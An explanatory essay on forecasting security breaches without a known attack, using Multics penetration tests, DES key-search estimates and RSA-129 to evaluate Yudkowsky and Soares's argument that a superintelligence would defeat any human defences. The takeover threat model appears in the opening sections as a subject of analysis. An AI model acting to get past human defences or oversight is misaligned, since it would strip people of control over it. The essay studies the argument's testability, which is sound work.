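# Predicting that a system will be broken without knowing how: the security record and its use in arguments about AI

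## The argument and the objection it answers

Some researchers expect that a superintelligence would defeat any defences humans set against it, though they cannot say how. A superintelligence is an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, including strategy and research. Critics call the prediction unfalsifiable because no possible observation could show it wrong. One reply is that computer security engineers make the same kind of prediction and turn out to be right. They often have to judge whether a system will hold against an attacker whose method they do not know, and sometimes they have correctly said in advance that it would not. The strength of this reply depends on the record of such predictions, including those that failed.

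The dispute borrows its vocabulary from security. A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working method of using it to make the system do what its owner forbids. A compromise is an attacker's success against a stated security goal, for example by reading a secret or taking control of a machine. Böhme (2024), in *Guarantees in Security*, gives the three usual goals: to stop an attacker from reading what they should not (confidentiality), writing what they should not (integrity) or disturbing the service for others (availability). A threat model is the defender's account of which attackers and attacks the defences have to stop. In a penetration test, the owner authorises a group, often called a red team, to try to break in.

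### The chess argument

The argument about AI starts from chess. Stockfish, a free chess program, is far stronger than any human. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which a gap of d points means expected odds of about 10^(d/400) to 1 in the stronger player's favor. A casual player rated 1100 therefore has about one chance in 1.3 million against a program rated 3549. The player cannot reliably predict Stockfish's moves, because anyone who could would be able to play those moves and be as strong as Stockfish. But the player can predict that Stockfish will win. This is an outcome-level prediction, meaning a prediction of the result without the steps that lead to it.

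Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrates the puzzle with the chess champion Garry Kasparov in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). Yudkowsky would guess the same next move for Kasparov as for a lesser grandmaster, because in both cases he can only look for the best move he is able to find. He believes that Kasparov is better in the sense that he puts more probability on final positions in which Kasparov has won, and many possible final positions would prove him wrong. He compares this to a ride to the airport in a strange city. The passenger cannot foresee a single turn, but she expects to arrive because she believes that the driver wants her to catch the flight, plans competently and knows the roads. Without those beliefs about the driver's goal and ability, she could predict nothing.

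A forecast of a game's result can contain information that forecasts of the individual moves do not. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, shows this with a thought experiment. Before each move by Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Kasparov in 1997, you write down a probability for every legal move. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to your probabilities. Your move-by-move forecasts for the two players are identical, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. An unlikely move from Deep Blue probably means that it found something you missed, while an unlikely move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. This difference can exist only because nobody is able to work through every line of play. It vanishes in a game as small as noughts and crosses, where people already know the best play, and Arbital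 concedes that the reasoning may fail in domains that are simple and closed enough.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, apply this argument to AI in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that the smarter an AI is, the harder it is to predict its particular actions and the easier it is to predict that it will reach whatever outcome it steers toward. They argue separately that, by default, people would not survive this outcome. Together, the two claims imply that the AI would win. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, from the same supplement, they call human extinction "overwhelmingly more likely" than survival, but deny that the book's title expresses complete certainty.

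### The charge and the security reply

Critics, including the founders of the AI company Mechanize in an essay on the subject, object that the prediction that a superintelligence will win fits any course of events, because it includes no method or date. As long as humans stay in control, its supporters can say that the AI was not yet capable enough. The critics conclude that the prediction should not be treated as a tested claim, since nothing observed beforehand could count against it.

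The charge relies on Karl Popper's standard for scientific theories. In *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, Herley and van Oorschot summarise it as requiring a theory to "stick its neck out" and risk contradiction by something observable. They do not treat it as a final test. People can disagree about what counts as a refutation, and Popper himself once called Darwinism untestable and later took it back.

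Yudkowsky has drawn on computer security for years, most fully in a set of dialogues about how security professionals think. Laid out as premises, the security reply runs like this:

1. Security engineers often predict that a capable attacker will compromise a system at a time when nobody can name the vulnerability that the attacker will use.
2. These predictions have come true often enough that ignoring them would be a mistake.
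3. They come true because of general facts about the contest. The system is large and its defender has to close every hole, while an able attacker with time to search needs only one.
4. The same facts would hold, more strongly, for a superintelligence set against human defences.
5. Conclusion: a prediction that a superintelligence would defeat those defences can deserve belief even though nobody can name the method.

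Böhme offers support for the third premise, arguing that defenders must assume exploitable flaws in any sufficiently large software system. One of his examples is seL4, the small core of an operating system. In 2013 a team proved that seL4 keeps information where its security policy allows, writing about 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code. Some four years later other researchers found Spectre, an attack that recovers secrets from tiny differences in how long a processor takes to do its work. The proof was correct about the properties it covered, but it did not cover timing. Böhme also points to the 2024 Pwn2Own hacking contest, where Manfred Paul demonstrated exploits for Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Edge. Someone could have correctly predicted that those browsers would be broken without knowing any of his methods.

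However, Böhme chose cases in which the attacker won. They illustrate the third premise but give little support to the second, which needs a base rate, meaning the share of similar past cases in which the event happened. Calculating that rate requires also counting the systems that people expected to be broken but that have not been.

### Why "this will be broken" cannot fail

Security researchers have also accused their own field of making unfalsifiable claims. In *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016), Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research makes this charge in the form of a proof, showing that a prediction that an event will occur can be verified but cannot be falsified unless it specifies a time interval.

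He calls the proof immediate. A single observation of an event can verify the claim that it will happen. Falsifying the claim would require observing that the event never happens, but every observer stops watching at some time T, and a history with no event up to T is consistent with the event happening the day after. So no run of observations, however long, contradicts the claim. If the claim is instead that the event will happen by a deadline D, an observer who has watched until D and seen nothing has refuted it.

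Herley gives the example of a bank account with a six-character password. If someone warns that an attacker will guess the password, even ten years without trouble can't refute the warning, because the guess may still come. Herley mentions that he had used a six-letter lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but by his own argument this doesn't refute the warning either.

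Herley was writing about security advice, not AI. He shows that the same gap makes it impossible to refute any statement of the form "unless you do X, you are not secure". To refute one, you would need a system that lacks X and is known to be secure for good, which nobody can ever observe. The list of precautions can therefore grow as new attacks appear, but experience can never justify shortening it. Following all the usual password rules would require a person with 100 accounts to memorise about 4,500 random bits, which he compares to memorising the first 1,362 digits of pi.

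The cryptographer Bruce Schneier called the result "both true and not true". Schneier (2016), in *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, accepts it for ciphers, because people can report only that many clever people have tried to break one and failed, and nobody knows what a smarter person with more time would find. He resists the gloomier reading because people can still compare the costs and benefits of different measures, though it is difficult. Herley agreed in the comments, and complained that people usually cut the comparison short by saying a measure is necessary "given a sufficiently motivated attacker".

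The attacker's method plays no part in the proof, and this matters for the dispute about AI. The warning about the bank password names a method, guessing, and is still unfalsifiable. A forecast that a certain team will have read a certain file by Friday names no method, yet it can be shown false on Friday night. So the critics are wrong if they mean that a prediction has to describe the attack before anyone can test it. The security reply also has a weakness. If an engineer said only that a system would be broken some day, that claim could be confirmed but never refuted, so a list of such successes is weak evidence of skill.

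### What a testable forecast has to state

Herley's remedy is to state what observation would refute the claim. A forecast that somebody will break a system would therefore need to specify the target, the attacker, the attacker's resources, a deadline, and what counts as success.

The need for a deadline follows directly from the proof. The need to define success follows almost as directly, because Herley has to assume that observers recognise a bad outcome when they see one. If the forecaster has not said whether a crashed web page counts or only a stolen file, two honest observers can watch the same events and disagree about whether the forecast was right. Specifying the attacker and the resources answers Herley's complaint about sufficient motivation. Otherwise, the forecaster can explain any failed attack by saying that the attackers were not good enough, or lacked time or money. The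 target must be specified for a similar reason. One bank holding out does not refute "Banks are insecure", and a bank that has replaced its software since the forecast is not quite the same system.

Chess shows how much the outcome of a contest depends on resources, which are easy to overlook. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal, rated about 1100, describes playing Stockfish 14 at full strength with some of its pieces removed at the start. Without its queen, Stockfish lost nine games out of ten, and without its two bishops the result was roughly even. When it lacked only a rook, titotal needed some fifty games to win one. The difference in skill was the same throughout, so the forecast "Stockfish will win" depends on its pieces as well as its skill. As titotal acknowledges, the experiment cannot show what would correspond to a queen in a conflict with a superintelligence.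 But titotal adds that secrecy, new technology and betrayal, none of which exist in chess, would favour the more intelligent side.

An ordinary chess game fixes all five items before anyone makes a forecast, which is a large part of why the chess prediction is so easy to test. A warning such as "hackers will get into this bank sooner or later" leaves all five open. The table compares the chess forecast with one that could be made from the warning.

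| What the forecast states | Stockfish against a casual player | The bank |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The player's king | The bank's public website, in the version running on 1 March |
| Attacker | Stockfish 19 | A five-person commercial penetration-testing team |
| Resources | A full set of pieces, an ordinary computer, a fixed time on the clock | One ordinary customer account, no inside help, the team's usual tools |
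| Deadline | The end of the game | Fifteen working days |
| Success | Checkmate or resignation | The team reads the balance of a test account that belongs to someone else |

The bank forecast does not describe a vulnerability or an exploit. If the team has not read the balance by the end of the fifteen days, the forecast was wrong.

A precise forecast that a system will be broken is much narrower than a general warning, and the warning could still be true if the forecast failed, since a better team might succeed later. If the forecaster gives a probability, one miss refutes little, so people have to score many such forecasts together. Experiments might supply these probabilities. In an early one, Erland Jonsson and a colleague at Chalmers University in Sweden had students attack a computer system and recorded how long they took. According to the *Conference Report* on the 1996 COMPASS meeting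 on computer assurance, the times appeared to follow an exponential distribution with a mean of four hours. Under that distribution, the chance of a breach within t hours is 1 − e^(−t/4), or about 63% after four hours and 95% after twelve. A forecast that similar students would breach the same system within twelve hours would have had good support, but it could still have failed.

### Three kinds of forecast

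Forecasts that state all five things can still rest on very different knowledge, and the bank password is enough to show the differences.

In a forecast with a known attack, somebody has already described the attack, and the forecaster predicts when it will become practical. For example, there are 26^6, or about 309 million, passwords of six lowercase letters. Trying them all takes almost ten years at one guess a second and less than four days at a thousand a second. The forecaster knows every step of this attack and has to predict only when an attacker will be able to guess that fast.

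A forecast from a partial attack is a prediction, made once somebody has broken part of a system or a weakened version of it, that the whole system will be broken. If a researcher shows that a login page reveals the first two letters of a six-letter password, about 457,000 possibilities remain, but it is reasonable to suspect that the same flaw will expose more letters. The forecaster knows that part of the defence has failed and may be wrong about whether the rest will.

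A forecast with no known attack predicts that a system will be broken when nobody has published an attack on it. For a bank, the forecaster may know that similar teams have broken into most similar banks, that the bank's website is large and that its owners wrote it in a hurry. These are general facts about attackers and systems, and they don't identify a way in.

The chess argument implies that the prediction about superintelligence has to be a forecast with no known attack. If people could describe the winning moves in advance, they would be as good at the game as the AI, and they could start to block those moves. So Yudkowsky and Soares cannot point to a described attack that is becoming easier to carry out. A forecast from a partial attack would need a case in which an AI had already beaten a weakened version of the defences, and some reason to think the same approach would beat the full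 version. Without such a case, the prediction rests on general knowledge about strong attackers and complicated defences.

This limits which parts of the security record can support the first two premises of the reply. Some cryptographers correctly predicted that a cipher would be broken because they could already estimate what the machine to break it would cost, and their success shows skill at estimating costs. The premises are about people who knew of no attack but still predicted that a system would be broken, and who gave a date by which the prediction could be proved wrong.

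## The first penetration teams, 1967 to 1980

Cryptographers planned for a well-informed enemy long before anyone attacked a computer. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught in Paris, wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay safe even if the enemy captures everything except the key. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, likewise assumed in 1949 that the enemy knows the system. Neither man was predicting that the enemy would win, and Shannon proved that one cipher, the one-time pad, is secure against unlimited computing power if the key is random, secret, as long as the message and never reused. The rule implies only that designers shouldn't rely on attackers not learning how the system works.

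In the late 1960s, people working for the American military went further and began to expect whole classes of computer to fail.

### Shared computers and the malicious user

Early computers ran one person's job at a time, so an operator could keep secret work apart from the rest. With time-sharing, many people used one machine at once, and only the operating system kept users without clearance from reading secret files. *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (Ware, 1979) records that the Advanced Research Projects Agency set up a task force on the problem in October 1967. The task force met until 1969, and from 1970 organisations with the right clearance could obtain its classified report, according to *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015).

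The task force concluded that existing technology could protect a closed system, in which every user had a clearance and worked at a guarded terminal, but not an open one, which uncleared people could reach from unguarded terminals. This judgement covered open systems as a class, did not depend on any particular flaw, and set no date by which such a system would be broken.

Two years later, a more detailed study for the Air Force, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), identified the main threat as a "malicious user", someone who may legitimately use the machine and write programs for it. Anderson expected such a user to succeed because of how manufacturers built operating systems. A typical one had more than 100,000 instructions, and nearly all of them ran with full privileges, so a mistake almost anywhere could give an attacker control of the whole machine. Nobody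 could check every path through that much code. Anderson was also generalising from experience, since programmers had already broken into several commercial systems with little difficulty.

Some officials hoped to certify a system by hiring experts to attack it. Anderson replied that such attempts had generally ended with the system being refused certification, and that even a failed attack would not justify certifying it. A large system might still contain a way in that the team had missed, and the manufacturer's next update might add another.

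This is a sound rule for certification, but a forecaster can learn something from a failed attack. Suppose 95% of systems of one type have a serious flaw, and a team finds a way into 90% of the flawed ones. If the team fails, the chance that the system is flawed drops from 95% to about 66%. That is far too high for a machine holding military secrets, but the failure is still evidence against the prediction. How strong that evidence is depends on the team's record, which few people in 1972 could have supplied.

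### Why repairs did not add up to security

Anderson thought that patching holes after successful attacks hid the routes into a system and did little about the underlying problem. Clark Weissman, who sat on Anderson's panel, similarly calls "hack and patch" a losing method in *Handbook for the Computer Security Certification of Trusted Systems* (1995), because one remaining hole is enough for an attacker. Landwehr (1994) writes that finding and patching flaws was a mostly unending task, and that some repairs introduced new flaws.

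Anderson proposed to start from a mechanism that would check every reference a program made to data. It had to be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass, and small enough to test fully. His pessimism therefore applied to large systems whose designers had added security afterwards, not to every possible computer.

### The evaluation of Multics

Multics was a harder target. Its designers had made security a goal from the start in 1965, and Honeywell sold it as a commercial product. When the Air Force proposed improving its security, Honeywell at first declined because it considered Multics secure enough. The Air Force then commissioned an attack to show otherwise. Two of its officers, Paul Karger and Roger Schell, carried out the attack between March 1972 and June 1973 and published the results in *Multics Security Evaluation* (1974). They reprinted the report with a commentary in *Thirty Years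 Later* (2002).

Both men had worked on Multics at MIT but had left the project before anyone thought of the evaluation. They had only ordinary accounts on the MIT machine, their main target. They could read the system's source code, as any user there could, and rehearse on a similar machine at an Air Force centre in Rome, New York. Their combined effort was less than that of one person working half-time. They judged that a recent computer science graduate with nine months' experience of programming Multics could have done the same.

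Before searching, they hypothesised that the design was sound but that its builders had improvised the implementation, leaving weaknesses in the hardware, the software and the operating procedures. They set out to find one weakness in each area and found at least one in each.

Karger and Schell found the hardware flaw by accident. They had written a program to test whether random component failures would ever switch off the protection. It ran about 69,000 tests over 1,100 hours and found no such failure, but the tests showed that one sequence of instructions skipped the permission check. Honeywell engineers had introduced the error while modifying the machine at MIT, and then copied it to every other site.

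One of the software flaws shows how a correct check can still fail. When a user's program asked the privileged core of Multics to write to an address, a checking routine first followed the address to see whether the user had permission to write there. The attackers supplied an address that changed each time the machine used it, so the checker reached a permitted location and the core then wrote to a forbidden one. MIT happened to close this hole in February 1973 by banning that kind of address, but the general problem of checking what users supply remained.

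The attackers used such flaws to build tools that could read and change protected memory, impersonate any user, copy the file of encrypted passwords and reset the dates that would have revealed their changes. Karger and Schell estimated the effort as follows.

| What they broke or built | Hours to find | Hours in total |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware permission check | 60 | 73 |
| Checking of addresses from users | 1 | 30 |
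| Jump into privileged code | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Unprotected stack register | 0.5 | 88.5 |
| Forged user identity | 5 | 15 |
| Hidden trap door | 5 | 18 |
| Password file | 1 | 30 |
| All tasks | 73 | 257 |

The computer time cost $1,560. Finding the three software flaws took about two hours in total, and most of the remaining effort went into making them convenient to use.

Honeywell's next machine, the 6180, moved key protections into hardware and blocked all of these attacks. Karger and Schell soon found new ones. They had a working exploit for one of them less than five hours after discovering it, and on 14 September 1973 they used it to put an unauthorised message on the operator's console at Honeywell's own plant in Phoenix. Honeywell did not find the cause until March 1974.

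### The compiler trap door

An attacker who relies on a flaw loses access when somebody repairs it. A trap door, hidden code that lets its author back in, avoids this problem. The safest place to hide one is in the machine code that the computer runs, because programmers read the source code instead. But the trap door disappears whenever the owner rebuilds the system with a compiler, the program that translates source code into machine code.

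Karger and Schell described a way around this. The attacker alters the compiler so that it detects when it is translating part of the system's core and adds the trap door to the output. The compiler was written in the language it translated, so the altered version could also detect the compiler's source code and add the alteration to each new copy. The owner could then read every line of source code, rebuild everything and still have the trap door. Karger and Schell did not build this trap door, but estimated that it would take perhaps five times the effort of their other attacks. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, later put one like it into an early version of Unix. He described it in his 1984 Turing Award paper and credited the idea to an "unknown Air Force document".

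They did plant a simpler, disarmed trap door in the MIT system where developers prepared software for the 6180. By their account, Honeywell then shipped it to the Pentagon, and nobody noticed it until a security audit at General Motors about a year after the 1974 report. According to Multicians, a website by former Multics developers, nobody ever discovered a back door in any 6180. Both accounts can be true only if a disarmed trap door does not count as a back door.

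### The flaw hypothesis method

Weissman had meanwhile turned this kind of search into a procedure at the System Development Corporation, a defence contractor. His colleague Richard Linde described it in *Operating System Penetration* (1975). It has four steps:

1. The team studies the manuals, the code and the way people run the system, until it understands how the controls should work.
2. It writes down flaws that the system might have, guided by the kinds of flaw that other systems have had.
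3. It tests these guesses, first on paper and then, where necessary, on the machine.
4. For each confirmed flaw, it asks what general mistake lies behind it and looks for the same mistake elsewhere.

Weissman adds a fifth step, repair, which testers usually leave to others, according to UC Davis' *ECS 235A, Computer and Information Security* (2025).

The second step involves prediction. Linde's paper lists general flaws, such as trusting a value without checking it or leaving one user's data in memory for the next user to read. Weissman's later list of places to look includes unclear designs, incomplete interfaces and the state of a system when it starts up. A team can therefore suspect a kind of flaw before seeing any example of it in the system being tested.

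Karger and Schell reasoned this way about the stack register in the table. The designers of Multics had at first locked this register so that only privileged code could change it, and much of the system's core relied on the lock. After unlocking it, the designers began to search the core for code that still assumed it was locked. Karger and Schell correctly guessed that the search had missed some of this code because the core was so large.

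Teams also rank their guesses before testing them. The ATIS glossary entry for *flaw hypothesis methodology* includes the estimated probability that each flaw exists among the ranking criteria. These estimates help explain how someone can expect a break without knowing which flaw will allow it. If a team lists twenty possible flaws and gives each a 10% chance of being real, each flaw is unlikely, but if the guesses are independent, the chance that at least one is real is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. The guesses are seldom fully independent, because a careful group of programmers will have avoided many of the listed flaws, so the true figure could be much lower.

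A list of flaws drawn from other systems can also mislead. Input that is too long and spills into neighbouring memory has been one of the most common ways to break into modern computers, but the published record of Multics flaws has almost no cases of it. Multics's main programming language required a maximum length for every piece of text, and the hardware could prevent data from being run as code.

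The early record is too incomplete to calculate a success rate for the method. Weissman concluded from twenty years of tests that systems in the lower classes of the American government's security ratings resist attack weakly, but this is a summary rather than a count of successful attacks. Karger and Schell complained that managers of penetrated systems kept most reports from the public. Landwehr, who collected published flaws from this period and later, warned that his collection was not a valid statistical sample.

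### Predicted in advance or reported afterwards?

Multics comes closest to a real test because Honeywell and the Air Force disagreed about whether the system was secure enough, and the attack showed that the Air Force was right. Karger and Schell had a definite target, limited resources and a goal of one flaw per area, which is most of what a testable forecast needs. But they had no published deadline, and they first printed their hypothesis in the report that announced their success. Readers have to trust that they would have reported an unsuccessful attack as openly. They did report their result for component failures, which is some reason to trust them.

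Their 1974 statement that the 6180 had further flaws was hardly a prediction, because they already knew of some. That February, Schell had received *Revision 6 of the list of Multics security holes* (Saltzer 1974), a memo listing verified flaws that MIT had not yet fixed. Their claim that the older machine had other, unidentified flaws was a real prediction, made without a known attack, but it had no deadline.

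In 2002 they judged that their warnings about malicious software had all come true, including those about dishonest developers, tampered updates and code that takes over a machine as it starts. These were good warnings. But they had described the attacks themselves and carried out a version of one, so they were predicting that other people would use known methods. Schell's warnings to the Air Force were more cautious. In an essay first printed in 1979, Schell (2015) argued that a disastrous penetration could happen because the machines were weak and the Soviets had the skill and motive to attack them, but he admitted that its probability of success was partly unknown.

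In their 2002 commentary, Karger and Schell called it unthinkable that another thirty years would pass without either "horrific cyber disasters" depriving society of much of the value of computers or manufacturers delivering products with effective security. The forecast's deadline is 2032, but they did not say how bad a disaster would have to be or how a buyer would recognise effective security.

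## Forecasting the break of DES and RSA-129 from its cost, 1975 to 1999

In the 1970s, cryptographers argued about the future of DES, a new American cipher, in much more exact terms than Karger and Schell used. They all knew one way to break it but disagreed about what that would cost.

The National Bureau of Standards, the American government's standards laboratory, published a proposed cipher in March 1975 and adopted it two years later as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). A team at IBM had designed it with advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's codemaking and codebreaking agency. DES encrypts data in 64-bit blocks with a secret 56-bit key. Each bit is 0 or 1, so there are 2^56, or about 72 quadrillion, possible keys.

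### Trying every key

Anyone can attack such a cipher by exhaustive search, which means trying the keys one after another. The attacker needs one block of a message in both its original and its encrypted form. A machine encrypts the original under each key in turn and compares the result with the encrypted block. If they match, it tries the key on a second pair of blocks to check whether the match was a coincidence. On average the search succeeds halfway through, and dividing the keys among a thousand machines makes it a thousand times faster.

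What mattered was how many keys a second an attacker could afford to try. Meissner (1976), in *Report of the Workshop on Estimation of Significant Advances in Computer Technology*, describes a meeting that the Bureau held in August 1976 to work this out. The Bureau's own test equipment would have needed about 17,000 years to try every key. Whitfield Diffie, a cryptographer at Stanford University, presented a design that he had worked out with his colleague Martin Hellman. Their machine would have a million special chips, each testing one key every microsecond:

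- 10^6 chips × 10^6 keys a second = 10^12 keys a second
- 2^56 ÷ 10^12 ≈ 72,000 seconds, or 20 hours, to try every key, and 10 hours on average

Diffie and Hellman, who published the design in 1977, put the machine's price at $20 million and the cost of each key at about $5,000. The cost per key spreads the price over about 4,000 keys, or four and a half years of continuous running. They expected cheaper computing to cut the cost to perhaps $50 a key within ten years. They wanted keys of at least 128 bits, which is the shortest key length in AES, the successor to DES. Each extra bit doubles the search, so a 128-bit key would have taken about 5 × 10^21 times longer to search for than a DES key.

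Engineers at the meeting objected that a chip would need 40 microseconds for each key and would cost more than the $10 that Diffie and Hellman had allowed. One group estimated that a similar machine, with chips at $50 each, would cost $72 million and be completed in 1990, with a 10–20% chance of success. It included a probability because Julian Bigelow of the Institute for Advanced Study had asked for one. Few forecasts in the security record are as complete. Some participants also warned that a longer key would not fit on one chip for another year or two.

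The critics of DES remained a minority. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) reported that the "overwhelming majority" of scientists the committee's staff consulted thought DES was more than adequate for at least five to ten years.

### From paper designs to a working machine

Many people refined the estimate over the next two decades. In his foreword to *Cracking DES*, Diffie (1998) recalls that he first estimated $650 million for a machine that would find a key in a week. In 1981 Robert Jueneman, who worked at a satellite company, predicted that a $500,000 machine would find a key every hour by 1985, and that a $10 million machine would find one every two seconds by 1995.

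Wiener (1993), in *Efficient DES Key Search*, replaced such guesses with a complete design. Michael Wiener, who worked at Bell-Northern Research, a Canadian telephone laboratory, specified the chip down to its logic gates, using only mature technology. DES processes each block in sixteen rounds. Wiener gave each round its own circuit, as on an assembly line, so that a chip worked on sixteen keys at once and finished one every clock cycle. A machine with 57,600 of these chips would cost $1 million, plus about $500,000 for development, and would find a key in 3.5 hours on average. Wiener (1997), in *Efficient DES Key Search An Update*, cut the time to 35 minutes for the same money.

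According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Overview*, the NSA's deputy director, William Crowell, told Congress in June 1997 that 78,000 computers had taken 96 days to break one DES message. Volunteers had done this search over the internet to win a public contest, but they used ordinary computers, which are badly suited to the task. Wiener calculated that 21 of his updated chips would have matched all 78,000. Crowell added that the same effort would have taken 7,000 years with a 64-bit key. Eight more bits multiply the work by 256, so the figure should have been about 67 years.

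The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American civil-liberties group, built a machine to settle the argument. Fewer than ten people worked on it part-time over about eighteen months. In July 1998 the machine won another of the contests after searching for 56 hours at 88 billion keys a second, the foundation announced that week. At that speed it had tried only about a quarter of the keys, so the builders were somewhat lucky. The table gives the average times.

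| Design or machine | Price | Keys tried per second | Average time to find a key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffie and Hellman's design, 1976 | $20 million | 1 trillion | 10 hours |
| Wiener's design, 1993 | $1 million | 2.9 trillion | 3.5 hours |
| Wiener's update, 1997 | $1 million | 17 trillion | 35 minutes |
| Electronic Frontier Foundation's machine, 1998 | $210,000 | 92 billion | 4.5 days |

The Foundation's price includes development, which Wiener's prices leave out. Per dollar, the Foundation's machine searched about nine times as fast as Diffie and Hellman's design and about a sixth as fast as Wiener's 1993 design. Its builders said they could have made it faster or cheaper by spending more on design. In January 1999, the machine and volunteers' computers around the world together found another key in less than 23 hours, testing 240 billion keys a second, according to the Electronic Frontier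 Foundation (1999).

The builders wrote that there was "nothing revolutionary" in their machine, and that people could have built slower or costlier versions five or ten years earlier. It carried out the search that Diffie had described in 1976. What the forecasters had to get right was the price, and they missed it in both directions:

- Diffie and Hellman were too hopeful about the pace. With their method of spreading the cost, Wiener's 1993 machine comes to about $90 a key before development and inflation, so the hundredfold fall that they expected within ten years took more like seventeen.
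- The engineers who priced a machine at $72 million for 1990 were too cautious. Scaled down to the same speed, Wiener's design would have cost about $350,000 plus development only three years later.
- Jueneman was far too hopeful. Wiener's figures for a $10 million machine were 21 minutes in 1993 and 3.5 minutes in 1997, against Jueneman's two seconds for 1995.
- Gilles Garon and Richard Outerbridge, whose estimates Wiener cites, expected a $1 million machine to need nine days in 1995. For the money, this is slightly worse than Diffie and Hellman had promised for 1976.

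The scientists whom the Senate staff consulted were right on the public record, since nobody announced a break of DES within ten years. But someone may have broken it earlier without announcing it. The Foundation assumed that the NSA had been building DES-cracking machines for years, and an agency that had one would have kept it secret.

### The suspected weakness in the S-boxes

Diffie began to suspect the cipher before he saw it. In the autumn of 1974 he reasoned that the NSA would not want a strong national standard, which would keep it from reading messages, or want to endorse a weak one, which would embarrass it if the weakness were discovered. When the proposal came out, he thought the short key was the agency's way around this problem.

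Other critics suspected a second weakness, in the S-boxes, eight tables that each turn six bits into four in every round of DES. They are the only nonlinear part of the cipher, and without them it would be trivial to break. IBM published the tables but not its reasons for choosing them, and explained that the NSA had asked it to keep those reasons secret. The Senate committee found that the NSA had convinced IBM to accept a shorter key and had indirectly helped with the S-boxes, but had not tampered with the design. Outsiders could not check this finding.

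Don Coppersmith, who had helped design the DES substitution tables (S-boxes) at IBM, explained their design and IBM's secrecy about it in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). By 1974 his team knew of a powerful attack, now called differential cryptanalysis, and chose the tables to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept its design rules secret because they would have revealed the attack to other countries. The Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir later discovered the attack independently and published it in the early 1990s.

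In differential cryptanalysis, the attacker obtains the encryptions of two messages, a and b, that differ in a known way. Before the bits of a message enter an S-box, DES combines them with key bits k by an operation written ⊕, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree. The same key acts on both messages, so it cancels out:

(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

The attacker therefore knows the difference entering the S-box without knowing the key. Some input differences produce particular output differences unusually often, so the attacker can guess how the difference will change from round to round. When a pair of messages matches this guess to the end, the attacker learns something about the key.

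IBM's rules made such predictions unreliable. For any input difference, at most 8 of the 32 possible pairs of inputs could give the same output difference, so each S-box on the path cut the attacker's chance by at least three quarters. Other rules forced the difference to spread through many S-boxes. The attacker's best remaining path passes through three neighbouring S-boxes in every second round, with a probability of 35/8192, or about 1 in 234, each time. Biham and Shamir's attack has to get through six such rounds, so it needs about 234^6, or 1.6 × 10^14, messages, which agrees with their own estimate.

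The attack needs some 450 times fewer messages than there are keys, so on paper it is a shortcut. But the attacker has to choose all those messages and get the victim's machine to encrypt them under the secret key, which would take five years at a million blocks a second. Exhaustive search needs only a block or two of known text, and the attacker does the rest of the work on their own hardware. Linear cryptanalysis, which Mitsuru Matsui developed in the early 1990s, uses messages that the attacker knows but did not choose. It still needs about 10^14 bytes of them, and Coppersmith judged it much harder in practice than trying every key. IBM had been less well prepared for this attack. As far as Coppersmith could remember, the team's criteria did not include the rule that would have protected best against it.

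Coppersmith was defending his own work, but anyone can check the strength of the tables by testing them against the rules, and other researchers had already worked out several of the rules from the tables alone. The critics had correctly inferred that IBM was hiding something, but it was a defence, and on the public evidence their suspicion about the S-boxes was a false alarm. That suspicion is the closest thing in the DES dispute to a forecast of a break made without a known attack.

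### The 40 quadrillion years of RSA-129

Exhaustive search remained the best practical attack on DES for more than twenty years, so forecasters only had to follow the price of chips. Attacks on RSA, a cipher that Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman invented in 1977, were harder to forecast. An RSA user publishes a large number that is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who can factor the number can read the user's messages. In August 1977 *Scientific American* printed a message encrypted with a 129-digit number, now known as RSA-129. The inventors offered $100 for decrypting the message and were confident that nobody ever would.

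*The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage*, by Atkins, Graff and colleagues, describes how they solved RSA-129 in April 1994. The title is the hidden message. Some 600 volunteers with more than 1,600 machines did most of the computing over about seven months. They used the quadratic sieve, which looks for two numbers x and y such that the number being factored divides x² − y². Because x² − y² = (x − y)(x + y), each pair has an even chance of revealing the prime factors. The first three pairs failed and the fourth succeeded.

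Rivest had estimated in 1977 that factoring a slightly smaller number, of 125 digits, would take at least 40 quadrillion years with the best method known. Faster hardware explains none of this error. Rivest had assumed an imaginary computer, still beyond the hardware of 1994, that could multiply two 125-digit numbers and take the remainder after dividing by a third in a billionth of a second. Atkins and colleagues rated this computer at about 3 million mips (millions of instructions per second), against 35 for a good workstation of the time. Their factorization of RSA-129 took between 4,000 and 6,000 mips years of computing over seven months, so the volunteers' machines together had less than a hundredth of the power of Rivest's imaginary computer.

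The improvement came from better methods, as the times on Rivest's imaginary computer show.

| Method | Time on Rivest's computer |
|---|---|
| Rivest's estimate, 1977 | 40 quadrillion years |
| Pollard's rho method, probably the fastest with a published analysis in 1977 | 4 quadrillion years |
| Elliptic curve method | 2 months |
| Quadratic sieve | Less than a day, if its memory kept up |

Rivest could not remember how he had reached his figure. Atkins and colleagues suspect that he used the rho method and miscounted the zeros. If so, the miscount accounts for a factor of ten in the error, and the elliptic curve method accounts for a further factor of about 24 quadrillion.

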